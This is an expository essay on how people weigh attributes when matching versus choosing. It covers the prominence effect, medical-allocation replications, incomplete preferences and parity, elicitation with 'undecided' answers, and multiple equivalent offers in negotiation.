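Slovic's participants chose only between options that were tied, either by their own figures or because he told them to treat the options as tied, so their choices can't show whether the prominence effect extends beyond ties. In *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (2012, first published in 1988), Tversky, Sattath and Slovic compared people who chose between options with other people who matched them. Their best-known problem concerns two road-safety programmes in a country with about 600 traffic deaths a year. Programme X would reduce deaths to 500 at a cost of $55 million, and Programme Y would reduce them to 570 at a cost of $12 million.

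About two-thirds of the people who chose between the programmes took X. Others saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled in the figure that would make the two programmes equally good. Someone who writes that X must cost $40 million to be as good as Y implies that she would prefer Y if X cost $55 million. Only about 4% of the people who matched gave figures that implied a preference for X.

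Programme X costs $43 million more than Y and prevents 70 more deaths, or about $614,000 per additional death prevented. Most choosers accepted that price, while nearly all matchers gave figures that implied a lower one. A tie-break rule can't produce this difference, because Y was better than X on the matchers' figures. This is the strongest evidence that prominence can change the exchange rate people act on. However, it depends on comparing different people and on assuming that the matchers wrote down what they meant.

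Tversky and colleagues proposed that the weights people give to attributes depend on the task. Suppose the exchange rate between the important attribute and the lesser one is r_m when someone matches and r_c when she chooses, both in units of the lesser attribute. If two options differ by *a* on the important attribute, she will match them by giving the other option an advantage of r_m × a. When she later chooses, the option that is better on the important attribute is ahead by

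(r_c − r_m) × a.

Under this theory the prominence effect is simply r_c being larger than r_m.

There are several explanations for why the rate should change. Fischer and Hawkins compared two of them in *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*. Under *scale compatibility*, an attribute gains weight when the answer is in the same units, so people who answer in dollars pay more attention to dollars. Under *strategy compatibility*, people reason differently depending on the kind of question. "Which one?" is a qualitative question, and people can answer it by checking which option is better on the attribute that matters most. The answer to "How much?" is a quantity, so people have to weigh one difference against the other. The results favoured strategy compatibility, and when no gambling was involved, the prominence effect was much stronger than simple scale compatibility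 effects.

*Goal-Based Construction of Preferences* offers the related explanation that people give the prominent attribute more weight when their goal is to tell options apart than when it is to make them equal. Choosing involves telling options apart and matching involves making them equal, so this account and strategy compatibility make the same prediction for Slovic's experiments.

Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) had people judge gambles by rating their attractiveness and by stating buying prices, and found results inconsistent with the theory of changing weights. They preferred a theory in which the way a question is asked changes the process of judgement itself. If they are right, an asker cannot always convert matched values into choices by adjusting the weights in a fixed formula.

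### Choosing whom to treat

Erlandsson and colleagues applied Slovic's design to moral trade-offs. Participants imagined that their job was to decide which medical projects to fund. In each dilemma, two projects differed in one respect, such as whether they treated children or adults. In the matching task, half of the Swedish participants filled in a survival rate, and all other participants filled in a number of patients.

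The Swedish study began with 1,007 people on two university campuses. At least a month later, 151 of them completed the choice task by e-mail. The American study had 435 online participants after exclusions, who chose immediately after matching. The instructions in both studies encouraged people to choose at random if they found the projects equally attractive. The American participants also had a link to a random number generator, but the researchers did not record how many used it.

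Most people appeared impartial between women and men when matching. In Sweden, 88% matched 100 women with 100 men or gave equal survival rates, and in the United States, 95% gave equal numbers. When those same people had to choose between two equal projects, 84% of the Swedes and 82% of the Americans chose to help the women. Participants showed a similar preference for patients from their own country over foreigners.

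The table gives the percentage of participants who chose the first-named project in each dilemma, with the Swedish figure before the American one. The last column is the most demanding test because it covers participants who had already given the first-named group extra weight in matching. For instance, a participant who had matched 100 children with 150 adults later had to choose between treating 100 children and treating 150 adults.

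| First-named project | Everyone | People who had matched the groups as equal | People who had valued the first group more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children over adults | 80 / 88 | 82 / 88 | 73 / 83 |
| Women over men | 85 / 82 | 84 / 82 | 70 / 60 |
| Other patients over smokers and drinkers | 83 / 83 | 89 / 83 | 69 / 73 |
| Own country over another | 90 / 88 | 94 / 90 | 76 / 73 |
| Existing over future patients | 81 / 86 | 100 / 98 | 74 / 82 |
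| No side effect over a small risk of a deadly one | 71 / 76 | 93 / 97 | 59 / 59 |
| Patients facing certain death over patients with a 30% chance | 79 / 46 | 77 / 52 | 66 / 37 |
| Patients whose disease the participant partly caused | 67 / – | 69 / – | 39 / – |

Most of the majorities in the last column are large, but the figures for women come from only 10 Swedes and 15 Americans. The participants in this column often chose to treat fewer people. By their own figures this was not a sacrifice, because they had said that treating the smaller number of children was exactly as good as treating the larger number of adults.

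The pattern failed in two cases. Swedes who had given extra weight to patients partly responsible for their own disease mostly chose the other project. Erlandsson and colleagues had found this scenario hard to convey in a few words and dropped it from the American study. The preference for rescuing patients from certain death appeared in Sweden but not in the United States. Erlandsson and colleagues suggest that the Americans, who chose minutes after matching, still remembered the unattractive survival figures, or that these online workers answered less carefully than the Swedish volunteers.

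The researchers also included a choice between two identical projects. In Sweden, where the order was fixed, 61% chose the first one. In the American study, where the order varied, participants chose the two about equally often. Order can evidently affect choices between identical options, but it can't explain the main results. The order of the other projects also varied in the American study, and in Sweden more participants chose the children's project even though it was listed second.

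### A replication with costs and health risks

Persson, Erlandsson and colleagues (2022), in *The prominence effect in health-care priority setting*, repeated Slovic's procedure in a survey of 1,217 Swedish adults, with a preregistered analysis plan. In one scenario, about 1,000 people needed cancer treatment. One treatment cost a million kronor per patient and killed 1% of those who received it. The other killed nobody, and participants filled in the cost that would make it equally attractive. A second scenario concerned slipped discs, with a 2% risk of paralysis. Later in the survey, participants saw the treatments again, with the costs they had filled in, and had to choose between them.

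In the cancer scenario 90% chose the safer treatment, and in the slipped-disc scenario 94% did. The researchers then ran the survey with members of an international society for setting priorities in health care, most of whom had practical or research experience in the field. These experts chose the safer treatment 81% and 86% of the time, respectively. Both figures are more than eight percentage points below the public's, so expertise may have reduced the effect a little. But most of the experts, whose work involves comparing health benefits with costs, still did not treat the options they had matched as equal.

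The percentages exclude anyone who had not given the safer treatment a higher cost than the risky one. Among the public, this left 660 people in the cancer scenario and 844 in the other. The rule is reasonable, because people should clearly prefer a treatment that is safer and no more expensive, but the exclusions also show that a large minority either misunderstood the matching task or would pay nothing extra for safety.

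Slovic, Erlandsson and Västfjäll co-wrote both the 2020 and the 2022 papers, so the replications are not fully independent of each other or of the original. But they cover different populations, delays and subjects, and the majorities are too large to be due to chance.

### What errors in matching can explain

The simplest objection to all these experiments is that people fill in the wrong number. Suppose a participant values saving 100 children as much as saving 200 adults, but writes 150 by mistake. When she chooses between saving 100 children and saving 150 adults, she picks the children because that option is better by her own values. If she is asked again a month later with the same numbers, she makes the same choice. Her consistency then comes from an error that the researcher has copied into every later question.

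Errors of this sort can make choices perfectly stable, but if they are random, they can't make most people choose the same way. For everyone who writes 150 instead of 200, someone else writes 250 and consistently chooses the adults. The group would split about evenly, with each half sticking to its choice. Stable answers, such as the 80% in Slovic's second experiment, are therefore weak evidence against error, and the 78% majority for the more important attribute is much better evidence.

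The five student smokers Slovic excluded show persistent error. They seem to have overvalued whichever reference bundle they started from, and their later choices were consistent but went in opposite directions depending on whether that bundle was money or cigarettes. The five students who reliably took more money mostly did so whichever bundle they started from. One, for example, took more money in 11 of 12 pairs from the curves that started with money and in 11 of 12 from those that started with cigarettes.

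The 2020 data contain clearer signs that many matches were wrong. Some participants gave numbers that valued the first-named group less. For instance, someone might match 100 children with 80 adults, which implies that an adult's life is worth more. If her match were accurate, she would later find it hard to choose between saving the 100 children and saving the 80 adults. But outside the certain-death dilemma, Swedes who gave such numbers chose the first-named group in 143 of 145 cases, and Americans did so in 296 of 300. Most of them had probably misunderstood the matching task, perhaps by writing a larger number for the group they wanted to help more.

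These cases contribute to a negative correlation between matching and choice, reported in the 2020 paper's supplement, *Online supplementary material 3 (OSM 3)*. When the researchers averaged each person's preferences across dilemmas, the correlation was −0.34 in Sweden and −0.20 in the United States. People who gave the prominent attributes less weight in matching tended to choose by them more often. The researchers call this unsurprising, because someone who has matched 100 children with 80 adults then chooses between two projects, one of which is better in both respects.

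The same thing can happen with smaller errors. Each person chooses between projects that are tied at her own stated rate, so the more she values children, the more adults the rival project contains. If everyone matched accurately, every pair would be a true tie, and the matched numbers would not predict who chose the children. But someone who writes too high a number of adults makes the adults' project too good and tends to choose it, while someone who writes too low a number tends to choose the children. This produces a negative correlation between the number a person writes and her tendency to choose the children. The correlation is a reason not to treat each person's matched number as her exact point of indifference, but it gives no reason to think that people's real values reverse between the two tasks.

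Random error also makes the last column of the table more convincing. People who wrote a high number of adults were more likely than others to have written too high a number by mistake. Such mistakes should have made them more likely to choose the adults' project, yet 73% of the Swedes and 83% of the Americans chose the children's.

A more serious alternative explanation is that participants' errors run mostly in one direction. Erlandsson and colleagues mention *anchoring*, the tendency to start from a number in view and adjust too little. A participant who sees "100 children" beside the blank may start from 100 adults and stop at 150 when her true figure is 200. If the blank is in the children's project and she sees "100 adults", she may stop at 75 children when her true figure is 50. In both cases the children's project ends up better than a tie, so anchoring makes her more likely to choose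 it.

Slovic's baseball and student experiments are better protected against anchoring because he varied which attribute had the missing value. Suppose someone considers a player with a .286 average and 20 home runs as good as one with .274 and 30. If she fills in the second player's home runs with the first player's 20 in view, she may stop at 26, which favours the player with the better average. If she fills in the second player's average with .286 in view, she may stop at .280, which favours the home-run hitter. Over the whole group, the two biases should roughly cancel. People in the 2020 and 2022 experiments always filled in a number of patients, a survival rate or a cost, never the prominent attribute. Anchoring could therefore have added to the majorities in those studies, and the 78% from Slovic's second experiment is probably a better estimate of the majority without anchoring.

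Matching may also give too little weight to the important attribute for reasons other than anchoring, as strategy compatibility and the goal-based account both allow. Slovic designed the typist experiment to rule this out. Ten of 11 people chose B in it, and nobody had written a number, so a matching error can't easily explain their choices. But if matching and choice produce different weights, someone still has to decide which set is right. A person who matches at $400,000 per death prevented and chooses as if the figure were $700,000 may be neglecting lives when she matches or neglecting money when she chooses. These experiments have no outside standard for checking either figure.

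### Reasons people can defend

Slovic based his own explanation, that people look for a choice they can justify, on Tversky's theory of *elimination by aspects*. In this theory, a person picks one feature that matters to her, drops every option without it, and repeats until one option is left. Someone buying a car might first drop every car with a manual gearbox and then every car above $4,000. The method needs no exchange rate between features and is easy to explain to someone else. A later review, Slovic (2007), describes work on reason-based choice that builds on the same idea.

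The idea fits the typist's interview, where she kept looking for a reason to prefer B and would not decide by coin toss. It also fits the choices between women and men. Equality is the easiest answer to defend when people can write equal numbers, but when they have to choose, Erlandsson and colleagues suggest, helping women is easier to defend than helping men. On that account, people are trying to give an acceptable answer in both tasks, so an asker should not assume that the matched answer is honest or that the choice reveals a hidden preference.

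Some participants may have given equal matches to avoid the question. The American participants could write zero if they thought no number would make two projects equally attractive, and those who did so more often also gave more equal matches in the other dilemmas. These participants may have been unable to compare the groups at all. An experimenter can explore this possibility only by allowing answers other than a number or a choice.

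The evidence for justification is mostly indirect. None of the experiments with matched pairs varied whether people expected to explain their choices. The first participants in the typist study didn't know they would be asked for reasons until after they had chosen, so they may have come up with the reasons after deciding. The theory is also flexible, because whichever project wins a large majority can look easier to defend once the results are known. Slovic's second experiment is a partial exception, because each student said which attribute was more important, and the majorities tended to be larger when students thought it was much more important.

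Two older ideas about hard choices explain these results less well. The psychologist Roger Shepard suggested that people settle a difficult choice by temporarily adopting weights that favour one option. Restle thought they might ignore features one at a time, at random, until the choice became easy. Ignoring features at random would make people switch often and would not favour one attribute. Shepard's temporary weights could explain a single choice, but they explain a stable majority only if people keep adopting the same weights.

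Slovic suspected that ease of justification affects choices even when the options are not equally valued, and he gave an example from industry. More than 12,000 firms had adopted a programme called Zero Defects, which urged employees to get every job right the first time. The aim was easy to defend, but many firms found that productivity fell and production deadlines slipped as quality rose, and a large share of them dropped the programme. This is a plausible example of managers putting quality first and then finding that they were unwilling to accept the lost output and delays, though they may just have misjudged how large those losses would be.

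### Priorities and exchange rates

The experiments are quite useful for predicting choices. Someone who knows which attribute a person considers more important can predict her choice between matched options about four times in five, at least for subjects like Slovic's. He applied this to a government deciding between an alliance that offers better trade and one that offers better defence. If the two seem equally good to the government, but it considers defence more important, he would put the chance that it chooses the defence alliance at 0.7 or perhaps 0.8.

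These choices show an order of priority, but not how much of one attribute the person would give up for another. The applicant who matched $50,000 and 10 days of leave with $46,000 and 20 days could choose the first job for either of two reasons. She may use money only to break the tie, in which case a single extra dollar on the second job would change her choice. Or she may value a day of leave at $300 when she chooses, instead of the $400 she implied when she matched, in which case the second job would need to pay more than $47,000 for her to switch.

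A large majority doesn't show how strong the preference is either. In the logit formula, a 78% chance of choosing one option means that its value exceeds the other's by about 1.27 units of noise. That difference is $63 if a unit of noise is worth $50 to the chooser, and $1,270 if it is worth $1,000. The percentages for women and men have the same limitation. A participant who thinks saving 100 women is as good as saving 101 men could round the match to 100 men and then choose the women every time. A participant who would have wanted 130 men but thought it improper to write that down could give the same answers.

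To find the difference, the experimenter has to improve the rejected option until the person switches. The applicant with a tie-break rule would switch as soon as the second job paid slightly more than $46,000. An applicant who holds out until $47,000 may value leave at a lower rate, or she may only have a fixed preference, worth $1,000, for the higher-paid job. The experimenter can distinguish these two explanations by varying the size of the trade, as with the commuter's trains.

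Slovic, Erlandsson and Persson and their colleagues had people choose between the matched options but did not then raise the value of the one they rejected. In the road-safety problem, though, most people chose a programme that cost more than nearly all the matchers would have allowed, so prominence did more than break a tie, at least in that case. How far the same is true of the choices between patients, typists or bundles of cigarettes remains open.

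## Experiments that let people answer "equal" or "undecided"

People in different states of mind can make the same choice between two packages of nearly equal value. An applicant choosing between two such jobs, one with more pay and the other with more leave, may be indifferent. She may find them incomparable because she has no common scale for pay and leave. She may be in conflict, with strong reasons on each side that she can't reconcile. Or she may not have thought about it, and would have a clear preference after ten minutes' reflection. Only the indifferent applicant would trade pay for leave at exactly the rate set by the two offers.

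People could press a button to say whether a mile is heavier than an hour, but their answers would not show that miles and hours have weights. *A short dialogue on comparability of values*, a forum post, uses this example to respond to a common defence of forced choices, which is that people can always answer them. A commenter suggested a third button for "equal weights", but that answer would also be wrong.

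Forced answers can also distort a group's decision. Gerasimou (2021), in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, imagines three residents choosing between planting trees and building a playground. Anna prefers the trees, and Basel and Cora are indifferent. If each must name one option, Basel and Cora may both say "playground", which wins two votes to one although nobody prefers it.

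### The small-improvement test

Philosophers use a simple test to separate indifference from the other states. Suppose the applicant has no preference between job A, which pays $50,000 with 10 days of leave, and job B, which pays $46,000 with 20 days. The employer now adds $200 to job B. She certainly prefers the improved job, B⁺, to the original B. If A and B were exactly equal to her, she would have to prefer B⁺ to A as well:

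B⁺ ≻ B and B ~ A together imply B⁺ ≻ A,

where ≻ means "is better than" and ~ means "is exactly as good as". If she still has no preference between A and B⁺, then A and B were not equal to her.

The asker can keep changing job B's salary to find the range over which she has no preference. Suppose she always takes A when B pays less than $44,000, always takes B when it pays more than $49,000, and has no preference in between. Ten extra days are then worth between $1,000 and $6,000 to her, so her exchange rate is a range from $100 to $600 a day. A matching question would have produced a single number within that range.

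Incomplete preferences could also explain why some people match two options and then consistently prefer one. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) treats this gap between matching and choosing as evidence that people have no clear preference between some pairs of options. On that view, the applicant's matched salary and her later choice may reflect different parts of the same range, and neither has to be a mistake.

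The test doesn't separate incomparability from conflict or lack of thought. An applicant may also have an exact rate but know it only roughly, so she may not notice that a $200 improvement has made one package worth more to her than the other. The asker can give her more time or information and repeat the test. If the range shrinks, at least part of it was there because she hadn't worked out her answer.

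### Parity

In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), the philosopher Ruth Chang argues that some pairs of options that fail the test are comparable, although neither option is better and the two are not equal. She calls this fourth relation being "on a par".

Her argument applies to the two jobs. The $200 raise has shown that A and B are not equal. A job with the same leave as A but a salary of only $30,000 is plainly worse than B, so it is comparable with B. Raising its salary by $100 at a time eventually turns it into job A. It is hard to believe that any single $100 raise could stop it being comparable with B, so job A must be comparable with B too, even though it is neither better, worse nor equal.

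The philosopher John Broome has argued that cases like this may only show that "better" is a vague word. No single hair makes the difference between being bald and not, yet some people are bald and others aren't. A chain of steps that each look harmless can therefore lead to a false conclusion, and the two jobs may be a borderline case of one being better than the other. Chang replies that we can settle by an arbitrary ruling whether a borderline person is bald, but tossing a coin between two careers seems to leave a real question unanswered. This reply is more convincing for careers than for a few hundred dollars of salary.

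On both views, the asker gets a range of rates instead of a single rate, but the views differ on what a later choice means. Chang holds that a person can commit to one of two options that are on a par, and that the commitment gives her a reason to favour it. If so, a forced choice may partly create the preference the asker hopes to measure.

### Choosing several options, or none

In Gerasimou's laboratory experiment at St Andrews, 273 participants (after exclusions) chose from 50 menus, each with two to four pairs of gift cards. Every pair was worth £20 but covered different shops, cafés or restaurants. Participants could select as many pairs as they liked from each menu.

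About half of them had to select at least one pair. The others could also answer "I'm not choosing now". At the end, the computer picked one menu at random for payment. A participant who had selected every pair on it received one of them at random and £2.40 in cash. A participant who had selected only some of the pairs now chose one of those and also received £2.40, or switched to a pair she had rejected and received half as much, £1.20. Anyone who had postponed had to choose now and received £2.10, so postponing cost 30p.

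On two-option menus, participants who had to choose took one option 84% of the time and both 16% of the time. Those who could postpone took one option 75% of the time, took both 14% of the time, and postponed 12% of the time. This suggests that most of the postponed choices would have looked like definite preferences if the participants had been forced to choose. However, the two groups took part on different dates, so other differences between them may have contributed.

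To tell indifference from indecision, Gerasimou checked each participant's answers against three rules:

1. She can rank all the options, possibly with ties, and selects every option that is at least as good as all the others.
2. She cannot compare some options. She selects an option only if it is at least as good as everything else on the menu, and otherwise postpones.
3. She cannot compare some options, and selects every option that nothing else on the menu beats.

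Under the second rule, two options are equal to a participant if she always selects or rejects them together. She is undecided between them if she never selects either while the other is available.

Someone following the third rule never postpones, so she may select both X and Y because they are equal or because she is undecided. Adding a third option can show which. Suppose she prefers Z to Y. If X and Y are equal to her, she must also prefer Z to X, and she should select only Z from a menu of all three. If she selects X and Z, she was undecided between X and Y. This is the small-improvement test, with Z as the improved version of Y. Gerasimou cautions that the distinction is less secure under this rule, because the same choices also fit someone who is undecided wherever she has no strict preference.

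The choices of 56% of participants fitted one of the three rules with a total error of no more than 10%. The first rule was the best fit for 34% of all participants, and the two rules with incomparable options were the best fit for 22%. Nearly 80% of the people whose choices fitted a rule had at least one tie between different options. Nearly two-thirds of those with incomparable options, or about one in seven of all participants, showed both indifference and indecision. These figures count people with at least one such pair, so they don't show how common each state is across choices. They also leave out the 44% whose choices fitted none of the rules well.

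Participants who could postpone choosing made more consistent choices. About 13% of them were perfectly consistent with a single ranking, compared with 4% of those who had to choose. Some improvement is automatic, since people cannot contradict themselves on hard menus they skip. Still, simulated participants who chose at random from the same menus were almost never perfectly consistent.

Bouacida (2021), in *Identifying Choice Correspondences*, used a small bonus to find every option that a person considered best. The 214 participants chose among four paid tasks: addition, spell-checking, copying and a memory exercise. Some participants could select any number of tasks from a menu, and one drawn at random from their selection counted for payment. They saw each of the 11 possible menus at least twice, once without a bonus and once with a bonus of up to one cent that grew with the number of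 tasks they selected.

Without the bonus, someone who likes two tasks equally has no reason to list both, so her list may be too short. With the bonus, she should list both, but she may also add a slightly worse task for the money, which makes the list too long. If the two lists are the same, they show exactly which tasks she thinks are best. The two lists matched on every menu for 18% of participants. For another 40%, the longer list always included every task on the shorter one, so the true set of best tasks lay between them. Most of the rest failed this check on only one or two menus.

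More than half of all selections contained several tasks, although Bouacida had used tasks because earlier research suggested that people have strong preferences about them. Participants learned about the tasks from a sentence, a video or a practice session. Those with more information had more strict preferences, so some apparent ties came from not knowing enough. But ties remained common after practice. Participants could not postpone the choice, so someone who selected two tasks may have found them equal or been unable to decide.

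### When strong priorities conflict

The logit formula uses only the difference in value between two options, so it treats a choice between two trivial options much like an agonising one. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, propose a model that keeps the reasons on each side separate. A person has several priorities, such as saving years of life and protecting people with dependants, and each has a weight. Let s⁺ be the total weighted evidence for option A and s⁻ the total for option B. The person is

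- indifferent if s⁺ + s⁻ < τ_r
- in conflict if s⁺ + s⁻ ≥ τ_r and |s⁺ − s⁻| < τ_κ(s⁺ + s⁻)
- decided otherwise.

The two thresholds, τ_r and τ_κ, set how much evidence she needs before she cares about the choice and how clearly one option must lead before she chooses it.

Suppose both thresholds are 0.25, and she gives years of life a weight of 0.5 and dependants a weight of 0.4. On a scale from 0 to 1, patient A is ahead by 0.8 on years of life, and patient B is ahead by 0.9 on dependants. The evidence is 0.40 for A and 0.36 for B, a total of 0.76. She would need a lead of 0.19 to decide, but A leads by only 0.04, so she is in conflict. If each patient were ahead by just 0.1, the evidence would be 0.05 for A and 0.04 for B, and she would be indifferent. Under the logit formula, she would be almost equally likely to choose either patient in both cases.

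In this model, making a close trade larger doesn't make it easier. A commuter who values an hour at $22 and can save one for $20 has $22 of reasons to take the fast train and $20 of reasons not to. If she can save five hours for $100, the figures are $110 and $100. The difference is still less than 5% of the total, so a bigger trade may leave her conflicted rather than indifferent. The earlier calculation, in which bigger trades led to fewer errors, assumed that only the difference mattered.

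Some priorities cannot show up in single comparisons. Suppose someone must allocate two doses of a drug between two patients and wants each to get one. Her choice for the first dose then depends on who gets the second. If she weighs both possibilities equally, her concern for equality supports each patient equally and cancels out. Flanigan and Si prove that someone who sees only such comparisons cannot learn how much weight she gives to equality. If she also slightly prefers her own relatives, her answers will reflect only that preference, and a rule fitted to them will give a relative both doses.

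A respondent's wish for slightly unequal shares can also mislead the asker. If she wants one patient to receive 55% of the doses over time, she may favour that patient in every comparison, and the fitted rule will then give that patient all the doses. Flanigan and Si suggest asking people to describe their priorities in words, then using comparisons to find the weights. They have not tested this on people, but the examples are a good argument for combining direct questions with choices.

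They also simulated people who were undecided but had to answer. Some simulated respondents settled hard pairs by the most important priority on which one option was better, much as Slovic's students seem to have done. The usual fitting method then overestimated the weight of their top priority by 0.13 on average, where all the weights add up to 1. Others tossed a coin or favoured the patient most like themselves.

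Across these three ways of breaking ties, the error in the weights was between 14% and 24% of the maximum possible. Decisions made with the fitted rules lost only 0.5% to 2.6% of the value at stake on average, but between 17% and 39% in the worst cases. A tie-break rule can therefore seriously distort the exchange rates that an asker infers while doing little harm to typical decisions.

Allowing "undecided" reduced the number of questions needed in the simulations. With both thresholds set at 0.4, the total error in the weights fell below 0.05 after about 25 questions. When respondents had to pick a side, the error was still 0.16 after 100 questions, even though the simulated respondents followed the logit formula perfectly. An "undecided" answer helps because it shows that the evidence on the two sides is close, while a pick shows only which side is ahead. A single "undecided" button worked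 almost as well as separate buttons for indifference and conflict.

These savings come from a simulation in which respondents reported their indecision accurately, apart from some random noise, and the program chose its questions adaptively. When the thresholds were so high that respondents were undecided about most pairs, ideal forced answers worked better.

There is some evidence that people experience this kind of indecision. Flanigan and Si examined interviews in which 20 people each talked through three kidney-allocation decisions. They found signs of it, such as going back and forth or discomfort with choosing, in 18 of the interviews.

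### Asking the same question again

Repeating a question is another way to look for indecision. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney. The first study had 30 participants and the second had 82, with up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 questions. Six pairs of patients appeared in every session, with the patients and their features reordered to make the pairs harder to recognise.

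Three of the repeated pairs were easy, and participants in the second study gave their own usual answer to these at least 99% of the time. The other three divided opinion. In one, the first patient would gain 10 years of life and had an elderly dependant, while the second would gain 20 years, had no dependants and was obese. The answers split 53% to 47%. On these three pairs, participants departed from their usual answer 12% to 14% of the time, and about 10% to 18% of the time across both studies.

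Someone who answered 20 times by tossing a coin would depart from her more common answer about 41% of the time, so most participants were clearly not choosing at random. But some changed their answers much more often than others. The reported averages and spreads imply that two answers from the same person to a divisive pair would agree roughly 80% of the time, about as often as the answers Slovic's students gave a week apart.

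A pair that divides a group may be an easy choice for any one member. The 12% to 14% is therefore an average over people who had firm views and people who found the patients nearly equal, and the rate is probably higher for the second group. Consistent with this, participants changed their answers more often on pairs they found difficult. Slips can't explain much of the changing, because the second study asked people to confirm their choices, and they changed less than 2% of them at that point.

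Bouacida describes an experiment by Agranov and Ortoleva in which people knew they were facing the same choice several times and still sometimes changed their answers, so forgetting the earlier answer doesn't fully explain the changes either. Frequent changes suggest that a person is undecided, but a person may also give steady answers just by following a fixed tie-break rule.

### The case for forcing an answer

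Survey designers have a good reason to force a choice: people may use "undecided" to avoid a hard question, a risk Flanigan and Si acknowledge. If many people do this, designers lose information about the trade-offs that matter most. In practice someone has to receive the kidney, so a hospital may need to know even people's slight preferences.

Gerasimou's participants do not seem to have postponed mainly to save effort. With two options, they took about six seconds whether they postponed or picked one. With four, they took almost 13 seconds to postpone and nine to pick one. But postponing cost them 30p, and they couldn't leave the laboratory early by rushing. People filling in an online survey at home, with a free "undecided" button, have more to gain from skipping hard questions.

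An "undecided" answer doesn't precisely measure indifference, because even people who think carefully may give it for reasons other than a tie in value. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) mentions reluctance to take responsibility for what happens to others, and in its experiment people used a coin-flip option more than language models did. Slovic's participant who wanted to toss a coin between the typists may have felt the same reluctance.

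An asker can allow "equal" and "undecided" as answers, then ask anyone who gives one of them which option she would take if she had to choose. The asker then learns which way she leans without mistaking that choice for a firm preference. Gerasimou's experiment did something similar for the menu that counted for payment, requiring participants who had postponed their choice to make a final one.

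## Negotiation experiments with several offers worth the same to the sender

The people in the experiments described so far had little to gain from a misleading answer, but a negotiator may have a lot to gain, because the other side can use what it learns about her to charge her more. The packages are also equal in value to a different person than in those experiments. Multiple equivalent simultaneous offers are worth the same to the sender, but not necessarily to the recipient.

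### Building the offers and reading the reply

Suppose an employer has to agree pay and leave with a job candidate. The method has four steps.

1. Score the issues. As in the earlier example, a day of leave costs the employer $400, so he counts it as $400 of pay. Issues without a price need points instead. Program on Negotiation gives the example of someone who finds London much more appealing than New York and scores them at 100 and 50.
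2. Build packages with the same total. A salary of $100,000 with 10 days of leave costs the employer $104,000, and so does a salary of $96,000 with 20 days.
3. Present the packages together.
4. Read the reply. If the candidate takes the second contract, the ten extra days are worth at least $4,000 to her, or $400 each on average.

The candidate's reply shows whether a day of leave is worth more to her than it costs the employer. If she values those ten days at $700 each, the second contract leaves her $3,000 better off than the first. The employer gains nothing from that swap, but he has learned that leave is worth more to her than it costs him, so a further trade may suit them both. He could propose 30 days at $91,500, which costs him $500 less than either of the first two contracts. If she values the next ten days at $500 each, she gains $500 as well. Such trades remain available until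 she values an extra day at only $400. If she had taken the first contract, any profitable trades would have been towards less leave and more pay.

A tie-break rule matters little here unless the candidate's own rate is close to $400. The prominence effect could still mislead the employer. A candidate who names $500 a day as the pay that matches the extra leave, but who gives pay more weight when she chooses between contracts, may take the first contract. The employer would then stop offering leave that, by her own matching figure, she would gladly have given up pay for.

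Replies are harder to read when there are more issues. In an example from Program on Negotiation's *The Negotiator’s Dilemma*, a hiring manager values three packages equally:

| Package | Salary | Remote days per week | Length of contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100,000 | 1 | 3 years |
| B | $95,000 | 1 | 2 years |
| C | $90,000 | 2 | 1 year |

The candidate has asked for up to three remote days and a one-year contract. He replies that he likes B best but that the salary is too low. The article concludes that he is flexible about remote work and contract length, and more concerned about salary.

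His choice supports only part of this. Package A pays $5,000 more than B for the same amount of remote work, so he gave up $5,000 to shorten the contract by a year. A candidate who cared mainly about salary would have taken A. By passing over C, he showed that a second remote day and one year less on the contract are together worth no more than $5,000 to him. Only his complaint suggests that he is particularly concerned about salary, and almost any candidate might make that complaint, whatever he valued.

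The manager also can't tell how much of that $5,000 he would give up for the remote day alone, because C changes two things at once. She could have separated them by also offering a package with two remote days and a two-year contract, at a salary that made it worth the same to her as the others.

Each offer also needs to be one the recipient might plausibly accept. Program on Negotiation's *The Value of Making Several Offers in Business Negotiations* retells Medvec and Galinsky's story of a software company that gave its clients three options: $1 million payable in 30 days, $1.5 million for the same software payable in 120 days, or $1.35 million for an enhanced version payable in 30 days. The second option adds 50% to the price for a 90-day delay. Most clients who could borrow money elsewhere would refuse it, so the company learns very little from a refusal. A choice between the first and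 third options is more useful because it shows whether the enhancements are worth $350,000 to the client. The company's profits rose after it adopted the method, but many other things could have raised them.

### Six experiments on first offers

Medvec and Galinsky claim that the method gives negotiators an understanding of the other side's interests that they would be unlikely to get otherwise. According to Program on Negotiation's *MESO Negotiation Strategies and Negotiation Techniques*, the case for this and the method's other supposed benefits rested until recently on logic rather than empirical results.

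The main evidence now comes from Leonardelli, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Multiple equivalent simultaneous offers (MESOs) reduce the negotiator dilemma*. In six experiments, they compared opening with several equivalent packages and opening with a single package. They report three effects:

- Recipients saw several offers as a more sincere attempt to reach agreement. This made the opening offers stronger anchors, meaning that they pulled the final deal further towards the sender's terms, and the sender did better.
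- The two sides' combined gains were larger, because a set of offers was more likely to include an economically attractive starting point for the recipient.
- The sender gained a reputation for being cooperative, and the negotiation had a more cooperative climate.

Monash Business School's *The art of the deal* describes one of the experiments, a class exercise in which 82 MBA students negotiated the sale of a television show in 41 buyer-seller pairs. The licensing fee was the most important issue, followed by the number of times the buyer could run each episode and the financing terms. The students could also include a second show and an adjustment for advertising revenue, which depended on the ratings. Sending several offers produced more value than sending a single package. Because 38 of the 41 pairs reached a deal, this experiment could hardly have shown that the method makes agreement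 more likely. Across the experiments, sending two offers worked as well as sending three.

The second effect is what we would expect from chance alone. The sender values many packages equally, and a single one may suit the recipient badly. Similarly, Zheng, Chakraborty and colleagues point out in *Multiagent Negotiation on Multiple Issues with Incomplete Information* that even a package at the lowest value its sender would accept can be unacceptable to the recipient, although a different package worth the same to the sender would have led to a deal.

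Suppose the recipient's values for packages that are worth the same to the sender follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $3,000. If the sender picks packages at random, the better of two is worth about $1,700 more to the recipient on average than a single package. The best of three is worth about $2,500 more than a single package, so the third offer adds about half as much as the second.

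Recipients did not get that benefit. The Harvard article with the three job packages reports that people who received several first offers finished with slightly less than people who received one. They believed the sender was trying to accommodate them, so they made less aggressive counteroffers. If the combined gains rose in those same negotiations, the senders must have taken the whole increase and a little more. This is also a problem for using counteroffers as measurements, because recipients' requests depended partly on how the sender presented the offers.

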